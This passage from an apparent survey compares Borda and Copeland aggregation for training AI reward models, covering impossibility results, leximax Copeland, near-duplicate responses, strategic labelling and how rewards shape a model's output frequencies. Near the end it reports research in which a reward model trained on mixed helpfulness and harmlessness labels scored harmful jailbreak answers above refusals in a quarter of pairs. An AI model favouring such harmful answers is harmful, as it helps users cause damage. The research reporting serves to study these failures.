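Ge and colleagues extend the same idea in a second impossibility result. They prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates the Pareto condition for some votes. Training on majority labels is such a rule if it breaks ties consistently.

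Their proof uses four features and nine responses: eight at the corners, each with a 1 or −1 on one feature, and one near the centre that beats all the others. The rule cannot rank the central response first, so it must put some corner above it. For each corner, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five annotators' rankings in which all five prefer the central response to that corner. These sets all produce the same majority directions, so the rule returns the same ranking for each, and for at least one set that ranking reverses a unanimous preference.

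With free scores, Copeland satisfies the Pareto condition, even though it also uses only the direction of each majority and so doesn't distinguish unanimous majorities from narrow ones. Suppose every annotator has a consistent ranking and prefers a to b. Whenever a majority prefers b to some third response, those same people also prefer a to that response. So a wins every contest that b wins and also beats b, which gives a the higher Copeland score.

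That protection holds only if the rule can output the Copeland ranking. If the features rule that ranking out, a linear rule has to go against some majorities, and the majority directions alone don't show which ones were unanimous. A list of the unanimous pairs would be enough additional information.

### Leximax Copeland, step by step

Ge and colleagues' own rule uses exactly that list. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

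1. Compute every response's Copeland score and list all the pairs on which the annotators are unanimous.
2. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score. Accept the first one that some choice of weights can rank at the top while also respecting every unanimous pair.
3. Keep that response in first place and fill second place from the remaining responses in the same way.
4. Continue until every place is filled.

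Each check is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for weights θ such that

$$\theta \cdot \big(x(a) - x(b)\big) \geq 1$$

for every pair in which a must rank above b. The number 1 is arbitrary, because weights that give any positive gap can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1.

In the seven-response example, no weights rank m first, so the rule moves to the response with the next-highest Copeland score. This response is the favourite of one of the three annotators, and some weights do rank it first. The rule then puts m second and fills the remaining places in Copeland order. The final ranking is identical to that annotator's, even though the other two annotators prefer m to the top response.

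The rule satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues also prove that if more than half of the annotators rank a response first, the rule does too, and that the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. The rule does not guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner, and no linear rule could. It also fails separability, which requires that if two groups' votes give the same ranking separately, they give that ranking when combined. Copeland fails separability even when scores don't have to be computed from features.

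The computation is moderate for small sets. Ranking m responses takes at most m linear programs to fill the first place, at most m − 1 for the second, and so on, so 100 responses need at most 5,050. A whole preference dataset, with many thousands of responses sharing one set of weights, would need millions or more.

Data could be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The rule needs only majority directions and unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples. But a few annotators often agree by chance. If 80% of the population prefers one response, four randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it 41% of the time, and the rule would then treat an ordinary majority as an absolute constraint. In a large panel, one mistaken label is enough to remove a constraint that should be there.

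The rule also ranks only the responses in the data. Different weights can give the same ranking of those responses but order new ones differently, and Ge and colleagues do not say which weights to choose. They present the work as a theoretical framework, not as a replacement for current training methods.

When Kemeny's rule is limited to the rankings that some choice of weights can produce, it satisfies pairwise majority consistency and separability. However, it can reverse a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues show in an example with 20 responses. Adding the Pareto condition as a constraint prevents this, but the rule then no longer satisfies separability.

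### Measured violations

Leximax Copeland can also fail to return anything. If no weights respect all the unanimous pairs, it cannot fill even the first place. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every annotator's ranking comes from the same features, which real annotators may not satisfy. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and let each response's reward include a correction:

$$r(a) = \theta \cdot x(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

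A single linear program finds the weights and corrections that put every required pair in the right order by a fixed margin, with the smallest total correction. When there is a majority cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues choose the required pairs by sorting the responses by how many majority contests they lose and dropping every majority preference that contradicts this order. When no pair is tied, this is the Copeland order. They prove that this method never drops a unanimous preference or any of a Condorcet winner's wins. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency, and rank any Condorcet winner first.

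The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed reward model has to score new responses using the weights alone. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each required pair that the weights don't separate by the margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to discuss. In each of 2,710 cases, five people ranked four statements. Each trial combined 500 cases, with every response described by 768 features. The table shows the share of pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order.

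| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majorities | All required pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure also occurs outside constructed examples. Most of these reversals were avoidable, since another set of weights on the same features ranked those pairs correctly. Some errors remain even with the penalty, as expected from the theory. The program derives its required pairs from majority directions alone, so the second impossibility result applies to its weights too.

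The large gap in the second column is harder to interpret. The linear programs are fitted to exactly the pairs the table counts, while the Bradley–Terry loss is computed from individual votes, and a Borda ranking would contradict some majorities even if each response could be given any score. All the rates were also measured on pairs used in the fitting. With 768 weights for at most 3,000 pairs, the programs may have fitted peculiarities of these statements. Only a test on new responses could show whether their advantage carries over.

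### Would a richer reward model avoid the problem?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failures can persist even when the reward is more flexible than a weighted sum. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, a strictly convex loss such as Bradley–Terry's can violate both conditions with only two features and three annotators. For neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed number of units and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, such a loss can still violate the Pareto condition.

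Both proofs use enough carefully placed responses to determine how the best-fitting reward behaves near one of them. They then add a nearby response that everyone prefers to that one, placing it in a direction in which the reward falls. More flexible models require more responses. The construction needs 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for a degree-ten polynomial. It needs 27 for a network with two hidden units and 1,683 for one with ten.

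Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Even if it does, the theorem would show only that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. Measurements like those of Nasipuri and colleagues are needed to find out how often large reward models do so.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how richer features affect a reward model's fit. They compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a model that is given every vote share and can predict each pair separately. They split the difference into an embedding loss, which comes from responses that the features do not distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from vote shares that cannot be reproduced by giving each response a single score.

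In their example, three responses form a majority cycle in which every majority is two thirds. If the features are identical for two of the responses, the cycle can't be detected from the features, and all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero, but no reward can fit a cycle, so all the excess loss is agreement cost. The best reward predicts an even split on every pair in both cases, so the total excess loss is the same.

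Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse overall. In experiments with simulated votes and with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. If the richer features distinguish everything that the coarser ones did, a reward model can ignore the extra distinctions and copy the coarser model's rewards, so its lowest achievable loss is never higher. The rise in error therefore probably comes from imperfect fitting or from limits on the rewards that the fit allowed. Their decomposition is still useful because it shows that better features gradually replace one source of error with another. Once the features distinguish every response and the reward can depend on them in any way, each response can again receive any score, and the remaining error is the Borda theorem's usual misfit.

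### Choosing the comparisons instead

Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a solution that keeps the standard loss and changes the data. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the weights depend most on frequent kinds of comparison and on comparisons between responses with very different features. In the accuracy example, c and d each differ from a and b by at least 40 points of warmth, so comparisons of c or d with a or b outweigh the one between a and b.

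A linear reward provably satisfies the Pareto condition, even for responses that nobody has compared, if the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each feature difference before computing the loss, but covering all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem also describes the idealised limit of infinitely many comparisons.

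Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto condition matters most when the voters are a few written principles instead of many people. A large group will rarely be unanimous, but one response can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. A reward model that ranked the better response lower would be hard to defend.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails with uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure this is a defect. Suppose 51% of the votes come from people with one set of weights and 49% from people with another. The condition requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, and to switch entirely to the second if two percentage points of the votes change sides. They suggest that in many applications a developer might prefer a reward between the two groups' preferences.

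## Which fairness conditions does each rule meet?

Neither rule can reverse a unanimous preference if every annotator ranks all the responses and each response can have its own score, whereas a reward with shared weights can reverse one. The two rules differ on four of the main conditions voting theorists use to judge them.

| Condition | Requirement | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | A response that everyone prefers to another ranks above it | Yes | Yes |
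| Majority | A response that more than half of annotators rank first comes first | No | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner comes first | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Moving a response up on a ballot never lowers it in the result | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement | If two groups separately agree on who comes first, pooling them gives the same answer | Yes | No |
| Participation | Adding an honest ballot never gives that annotator a worse winner | Yes | No |
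| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two responses depends only on how each annotator orders those two | No | No |

Borda satisfies the Pareto condition because every ballot that ranks a above b gives a at least one more point than b. Both rules are monotonic because moving a response up on a ballot can only give it votes and take votes from others.

### Where the rules differ

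Borda fails the majority condition and Condorcet consistency. In the colour example, red wins under Borda although three of the five annotators rank blue first.

Condorcet's election with 81 voters shows why Copeland fails reinforcement. The ballots of 33 voters form balanced cycles, and Copeland gives a three-way tie in this group. It puts B first among the other 48. B is the only candidate that comes first, alone or in a tie, in both groups, so reinforcement requires B to win the combined election. But Copeland elects A. The three-way tie does not reflect the 33 voters' preference for A over B by 21 to 12, which is just enough to outweigh B's lead among the other 48. Borda avoids this problem because each candidate's scores in the two groups add up to its score in the combined election.

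Borda also meets the participation condition because it adds up points. An annotator who honestly ranks b above c gives b more points than c, so adding that ballot cannot move c past b.

Copeland can fail this condition with five responses. Suppose an odd number of annotators have voted, with these results:

- b beats a by one vote, and beats d and e by wide margins.
- c beats a and b by wide margins, but loses to d and to e by one vote each.
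- a beats d, d beats e and e beats a, all by wide margins.

Response b wins with 3 points, while c, d and e have 2 each and a has 1. Another annotator then submits the honest ranking a, b, c, d, e, which turns the three one-vote majorities into ties. Response b drops to 2.5 points and c rises to 3, so c wins, although the new annotator prefers b to c. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, this problem affects every rule that picks a single winner and always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists.

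Neither rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the colour example, two annotators could reverse the Borda order of red and blue by moving green above red. Under Copeland, all three colours tie in the cycle formed by Ana, Bob and Carla. If Bob moves green from first to last, red beats both other colours and finishes above blue, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives, any rule that accepts all possible rankings and satisfies both this condition and the Pareto condition must let one person dictate the result.

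### The case for Borda

Peyton Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies reinforcement and three mild conditions. The three conditions require the rule to treat all responses alike, elect the first choice of a lone annotator, and declare a tie if annotators are evenly split on every pair. Copeland satisfies these three, so it must fail reinforcement.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) also cites a result, published by Young a year later, that any rule that satisfies reinforcement and treats annotators and responses equally must award points by position on the ballot. Among such rules, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be computed from pairwise vote shares, so a developer who has only comparisons and insists on reinforcement has little choice beyond them.

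Reinforcement may be too strong a requirement. Under it, the first group's tie in the 81-voter election has no bearing on the choice between A and B, although that group favours A over B by nine votes. A weaker condition applies only when several groups produce the same complete ranking, without ties. The response at the top of that ranking must then win when the groups are combined. Maskin points out that Copeland satisfies this version. If no contest is tied, a Copeland ranking without ties must agree with every majority, and a majority preference shared by every group also holds when the groups are combined.

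Donald Saari argues for Borda on the grounds that balanced cycles of ballots should cancel out, as they do under Borda in the 81-voter election. The same idea applies directly to the margins in the colour example. Each margin is two thirds of the difference between the two options' Borda scores, plus a remainder, and the remainders form a cycle of equal margins.

| Contest | Margin in votes | Part from Borda scores | Cyclic part |
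|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Red over green | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| Green over blue | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

Blue's majority over red comes entirely from the cyclic part. If that part is meaningless, red should win.

A defender of Copeland has a better reply here than in the 81-voter election, where voters did cast the cyclic ballots. A balanced cycle in these colours would need someone to rank them green, blue, red, and none of the five annotators did, so cancelling the cycle means subtracting a ballot that nobody cast.

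Maskin weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives. His version lets the order of two responses depend on how many other responses each annotator ranks between them, but on nothing else about the rest of the ballot. This number matters because a response in between suggests a stronger preference. If an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the responses, the expected difference in utility between two of them is larger when a third is ranked between them.

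To see how this condition leads to Borda, suppose that annotators use only three rankings: blue, red, green; green, blue, red; and red, green, blue. If a third of them choose each, symmetry requires a tie, because the same reasoning that put blue above red would also put red above green and green above blue. The first two rankings both place blue immediately above red, so the weakened condition treats them as equivalent when comparing these two colours. Blue and red must therefore tie whenever those two rankings together account for two thirds of annotators. Blue must win if their share is larger, and red must win if it is smaller. Borda gives the same result, since blue leads red by one point on each of the first two rankings and trails by two on the third. In the colour example, only three fifths of annotators place blue above red, so red comes out ahead.

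Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that accepts all rankings and satisfies the weakened independence condition, equal treatment of annotators and responses, the weak version of reinforcement, and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness requires that extra support can break a tie, and continuity rules out sudden changes in the result as vote shares shift. Copeland is not continuous, because a response loses half a point when a narrow win becomes a tie. It also fails the weakened independence condition. When Bob moved green from the top of his ballot to the bottom, no colour lay between red and blue before or after, but Copeland broke their tie. Borda leaves them tied at 4 points each.

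Some of Maskin's assumptions matter only in special cases. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that meet the weakened condition and several others but are far from Borda, which is why Maskin also needs a form of reinforcement. For four or more candidates and a finite number of voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that only Borda, its reverse, and a permanent tie meet both the weakened condition and equal treatment. The Pareto condition excludes the last two. Maskin's own proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates by requiring that small changes in preferences not affect the result too much.

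*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow's condition in another way. Combined with five widely accepted conditions, the weaker version leads to a method called Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in each cycle and always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. The argument for Borda therefore depends on treating the number of responses ranked between two others as evidence of how strongly people prefer one to the other. This is questionable for language models, because that number depends partly on which responses the model happened to generate.

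### The case for Copeland

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two responses, majority rule is the only rule that treats annotators equally, treats the responses equally, and lets any gain in support break a tie. Copeland applies majority rule to every pair of responses and counts each response's wins.

Ariel Rubinstein justified the second step in 1980. Suppose the only information available is who won each contest, with no ties. Counting wins is then the only way to rank the responses that meets three conditions:

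1. The names of the responses do not matter.
2. If a ranks at least as high as b and then turns one of its losses into a win, a must rank above b.
3. The order of a and b depends only on contests that involve at least one of them.

Dominique Henriet's 1985 characterisation, which concerns the choice of winners, replaces the third condition with one about cycles. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, reversing all three results must not affect who wins. Each of the three responses still has one win and one loss within the cycle, so counting wins satisfies this condition.

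This resembles Saari's argument. Both rules treat cycles as uninformative, but Borda cancels them using the full vote counts, while Copeland first reduces each contest to a win or a loss. Rubinstein's conditions don't show which approach is right, because they assume this reduction. Borda meets similar conditions if the input is vote shares. May's theorem doesn't show which is right either, because it covers only choices between two responses, not how to use the sizes of the majorities when there are three.

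Supporters of majority rule can also choose Kemeny's rule or Split Cycle, which both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and, unlike Copeland, take account of the size of majorities. In the five-response example where Copeland and Kemeny's rule disagreed, Copeland chose a response even though 80% of annotators preferred a specific alternative. May's theorem provides little support for that choice. The case for Copeland is therefore strongest when there is a Condorcet winner, but it then applies equally to the other rules that elect that winner.

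### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues note that how many versions of an answer end up in a dataset depends on how developers sample and filter responses, as well as on what people prefer. The relevant condition is independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. It requires that adding copies of a candidate does not change the outcome.

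Under Borda, adding an exact copy of one response can change the winner. Suppose five annotators rank three responses blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. If a response earns one point for each response ranked below it, blue beats red by 10 points to 9. Adding a second green response that annotators cannot tell from the first, so that their votes between the two split evenly, makes red beat blue by 16 points to 15.

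| Response | Votes with one green | Votes with two greens |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Red | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 7 + 7 = 16 |
| Each green | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 + 3.5 = 5.5 |

Under Borda, red moves ahead of blue because it gets all seven votes against each green response, while blue gets only five. Under Copeland, blue ranks first in both cases because it wins all its contests.

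Under Borda, a slightly inferior copy can also help the original. In the colour example with five annotators, everyone ranks green immediately below red, as they might if green were a worse paraphrase of red. Blue beats red 3 to 2 without green, but adding green puts red first. A developer could accidentally cause this by generating a second, weaker draft of one answer.

Maskin argues that the weakened independence condition prevents spoilers, which are candidates who change the result by splitting another's support. But his framework treats a candidate who does not run as ranked last by everyone. If some voters then move this candidate to the top, the Borda gap between the other two stays the same. A paraphrase usually lands next to the original on a ballot, not at the top or bottom, which can put it between the original and a rival. Its position is also weak evidence of how strong a preference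 is, because an observer who knows that green is a copy of red should not infer a larger gap between red and blue from green's position.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang adapt Tideman's condition to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal rewards and all other rewards barely change. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model with the usual penalty on large rewards does not meet this condition.

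Their solution gives each response a weight w(a), equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data. The loss becomes

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} w(a)\,w(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2$$

A near-copy shares the original's region and therefore its weight. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response near the third leaves the first two with 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth with 0.42 between them. The reweighted loss ranks responses by their average vote share against opponents, weighted this way. The result is still a Borda ranking, but duplicates no longer count as additional opponents. In the example with seven annotators, blue stays first if the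 two greens share the weight of one.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if each annotator's rewards change only gradually as responses change and the annotator chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Annotators then split almost evenly between a response and a near-copy. The guarantee does not apply if everyone notices a tiny flaw in the copy and consistently prefers the original. Suppose that in the colour example, blue has half the weight, and red and its worse paraphrase, green, have a quarter each. If a response's comparison with itself counts as an even split, red's weighted vote share is 57.5% and blue's is 55%, so red still wins.

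They also tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but those focused on art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed.

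This experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often near-copies cause problems in real datasets. Developers would also have to decide how to measure distance between responses and what counts as the whole space. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers would then have to define similarity instead of detecting duplicates. The weights could also give a strange response a large influence only because nothing else in the data resembles it.

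When there is a cycle, adding a copy of one option can change who wins under Copeland. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, so each colour has one point. If the developer adds an exact copy of green, blue beats both greens and becomes the sole winner with 2 points. Each green has 1.5, including half a point for tying with the other, and red still has 1.

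Under Copeland, a Condorcet winner and its exact copies rank above all other responses, even if those responses are also copied. The Condorcet winner beats every copy of a losing response, just as it beats the original. If k of the n responses are versions of the Condorcet winner, each version beats all n − k others. Each of the others loses to all k versions, so it can win at most n − k − 1 contests.

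Near-copies are less predictable. A slight change in wording could turn a response's 51% win into a loss. Majority labels also exaggerate small differences between copies. If 51% of annotators prefer a response to its paraphrase, and both do equally well against everything else, the response scores a full Copeland point higher. Copeland therefore also fails Procaccia and colleagues' condition, though for a different reason from Borda.

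### Strategic labelling

An annotator who wants a particular response to win may do better by giving a false ranking. Suppose two annotators rank three colours red, blue, green; two rank them blue, red, green; and one ranks them green, blue, red. Blue is the Condorcet winner and also wins under Borda. The table shows what happens when some annotators falsely rank their favourite's main rival last.

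| Ballots | Borda points (red, blue, green) | Copeland points (red, blue, green) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6, 7, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| One red supporter ranks blue last | 6, 6, 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Both red supporters rank blue last | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both sides rank their rival last | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 |

Under Borda, one false ballot gives red a tie for first place, and two give it the win. If blue's supporters do the same to red, green wins, although four of the five annotators honestly rank it last. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* presents this objection in an imagined exchange in which Borda replies to Condorcet that the method is for honest men. With m responses, moving a rival from second place to last takes m − 2 points from it, so one annotator has more influence when the list is longer.

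Copeland gives less scope for this tactic. Red's supporters already vote for red over blue, so false ballots cannot help red further in that contest. They can hurt blue only by making it lose to green, which requires both supporters and produces a three-way tie. In general, no group can use false ballots to help a response it prefers beat the Condorcet winner head to head. The group has to create a new cycle or a tie, and it needs to know which majorities are close enough to change. But when both sides rank their rival last, green becomes the Condorcet winner on the reported ballots, and Copeland elects it too.

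Annotators usually do not know how others have voted, which makes precise manipulation difficult under either rule. An organised group could still vote against every response it wanted to discourage. Each false vote would slightly lower the response's Borda score, but would affect its Copeland score only in a close pairwise contest.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that accept every possible set of rankings and always choose a single winner. Under any such rule, if at least three responses can win and no annotator is a dictator, an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise.

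Rules can do better if annotators' preferences are restricted. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) considers preferences that always produce a Condorcet winner. A rule that elects this winner then satisfies Maskin monotonicity, meaning the winner keeps winning as long as nobody lowers it relative to any other response. This property fails when cycles are possible.

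Dasgupta and Maskin prove in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* that majority rule is the only rule that resists manipulation and satisfies the Pareto condition, equal treatment, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a requirement to produce a clear winner, on any restricted set of preferences where some rule meets all these conditions. Where majority rule produces a Condorcet winner, Copeland chooses the same response.

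Borda resists manipulation under very different conditions. Maskin cites a 2006 result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three alternatives, it does so essentially only when rankings are limited to a balanced cycle, such as blue, red, green; red, green, blue; and green, blue, red. An annotator limited to these rankings cannot move a rival to last place without also moving another colour, but preference datasets do not limit annotators in this way.

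## What does each rule make the trained model say?

How often a trained language model gives each response depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their ranking. It also depends on what the model tended to say before training and how far the developer lets it move from there.

### From rewards to probabilities

Developers call the model as it stands before this stage of training the reference model. As before, π₀(a) is the probability that it gives response a, and π(a) the probability after training. For a single prompt, the usual objective in Halpern and colleagues' survey is to choose π to maximise

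$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the model's average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. This penalty discourages the model from earning high rewards with text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the reward model is least reliable. The scale β determines how weak the penalty is, and it equals 1/τ in the earlier formula for direct preference optimisation. The best distribution is

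$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\beta r(b)}$$

Solving the formula for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives log Z minus the KL divergence of π from π*, all divided by β. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

For any two responses, training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one over the other by e^(β × reward gap). In the colour example, the standard fit put red's reward 0.31 above blue's and blue's 1.24 above green's. The table shows the resulting outputs if the reference model gives each colour a third of the time. The majority-label rows use the penalty on large rewards with λ = 0.1, since the rewards would otherwise grow without limit.

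| Labels | Scale β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares (Borda) | 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Vote shares (Borda) | 5 | 82% | 18% | almost 0 |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | 1 | 14% | 83% | 2% |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | 5 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

With vote shares, the same penalty would change the first row only to 49%, 38% and 13%, so the penalty does not explain why blue leads under majority labels.

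The trained model can still favor a lower-ranked answer if the reference model favors it. In the earlier example, where the reference model outputs blue 60% of the time and red 20%, the vote-share fit makes red more likely than blue only when β exceeds about 3.6.

These percentages describe an idealised optimum. Real training adjusts weights that all responses share, and it stops after a limited number of steps. The formula therefore predicts which responses will become more common more reliably than it predicts their exact frequencies.

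### Compromise answers and majority answers

Suppose a user asks whether a twelve-year-old should have a phone. The four candidate responses are a clear yes, a clear no, a careful balanced answer and a vague balanced answer. Fifty-five percent of annotators rank the yes first and 45% rank the no first, but everyone ranks the careful answer second and the vague one third.

| Response | Rank for 55% | Rank for 45% | Borda score | Copeland score |
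|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 4 | 1.65 | 3 |
| Careful balanced answer | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Vague balanced answer | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| No | 4 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 |

Borda puts the careful answer first, although nobody ranks it first. At scale 5 with an even reference model, the model trained on the vote-share fit gives this answer 84% of the time and "yes" 13% of the time. Copeland puts "yes" first, which gives 55% of the annotators their favourite response and the other 45% the one they like least.

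Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response with the broadest acceptance, and note the standard criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that Borda can give too little weight to an intense majority preference. A parent may need a balanced answer, but if the question were factual and 45% of the annotators were mistaken, the same votes would lead Borda to choose a hedge even though a plain answer was available.

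Borda does not always choose the compromise. Without the vague answer, the scores are 1.10 for yes, 1.00 for the careful answer and 0.90 for no, so yes wins. The careful answer came first only because the data included a worse version of it that everybody ranked below it. Whether a model trained on vote shares sounds bland can therefore depend on which drafts the developer sampled.

On close questions, majority labels can make the model favor the majority's response much more often than annotators do. With two responses, a reference model that gives them equal probability, and a scale of 1, a model trained on vote shares reproduces the split among annotators. If 51% prefer a, it answers a 51% of the time, and if 99% prefer a, it does so 99% of the time. With majority labels and λ = 0.1, it answers a about 89% of the time in both cases.

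A high scale can also hide a minority's view when the labels are vote shares. A 60–40 split becomes 88–12 at scale 5. As Kim and colleagues point out, standard RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the more popular of two responses, however small its lead. A developer who wants the minority's view to appear in the outputs therefore has to limit the scale as well as keep the vote shares.

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the majority-label loss, consider this disappearance of minority views a fairness problem. They suggest that when three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. For preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce, they propose a target based on the share of annotators who rank each response first. In the colour example, that target is 60% blue, 40% red and no green. They prove that standard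 reward modelling does not always reach such targets.

### When the minority cares more

Borda rewards broad acceptance, but that does not guarantee protection for minorities. Suppose the college-admissions chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues has mostly high-income customers, and these 80% would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A response that omits the grant then beats one that mentions it by 80% to 20%. With only these two responses, Borda and Copeland both rank the one that omits the grant first, so training under either rule makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

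The votes show how many students would rather not read about the grant, but not how much it matters to the others. Suppose reading about it lowers each high-income student's utility by one unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. The votes would be the same if each low-income student gained 200 units instead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a response's Borda score as the average of its percentiles in each annotator's ranking. An annotator who already ranks a response first cannot raise its percentile by liking it more.

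With more responses, Borda can still reflect part of the difference. Suppose there are six responses. One is a good answer that mentions the grant, four are clumsier answers that also mention it, and one leaves it out. High-income students rank the answer without the grant first, the good answer second and the clumsy ones last. Low-income students rank the good answer first, the clumsy ones next and the answer without the grant last. The good answer now has a Borda score of 4.2, against 4.0 for the one that omits the grant, but Copeland still ranks the answer without the grant first. The good answer wins under Borda because the low-income minority ranks the four clumsy answers, as well as the good one, above the majority's choice. With two clumsy answers instead of four, the majority's choice would win under Borda too.

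*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives another example of how comparisons limit the influence of strong preferences. Three models with separate preference data repeatedly update while observing one another. One model, with a quarter of the total influence, has a reward of 6 for response x and 0 for response y. The other two have a reward of 1 for y and 0 for x. Adding up the weighted rewards favours x by 1.5 to 0.75. But in a comparison, even a reward gap of 6 can count for no more than a certain win, which is 0.5 above an even chance. The first model therefore contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to x, while the others contribute about 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 to y, so y wins.

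A developer could instead ask annotators to rate how much each response matters to them and train on the average. That would help in the grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Labels that follow different standards

Mixing labels from annotators who follow different instructions can also hide disagreement. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels gave the harmful response a higher reward in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs. One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and the model gave the article a higher reward than a refusal. By the policy formula, training on that reward would make the article more likely relative to the refusal than it was in the reference model.

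This last step is a prediction, since the researchers tested reward models but did not train a chatbot on them. The experiment shows that one score can hide a conflict between two standards, but it did not measure how often a chatbot trained on such a score would give the harmful answer.

Their distributional reward models, which output a range of scores, reduced the problem only when the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the range. When they ranked by the middle, the two versions scored the harmful response higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs, more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking by the low end gave about 66% accuracy in judging helpfulness, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

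Majority labels would probably not solve this problem. If each pair had equally many labels from the two standards, the labels would split about evenly on pairs where the standards conflict. The majority label would then depend on which standard happened to have an extra vote or more consistent annotators. Using only that label would also remove the evidence of the conflict.

### Choosing a distribution instead of a ranking

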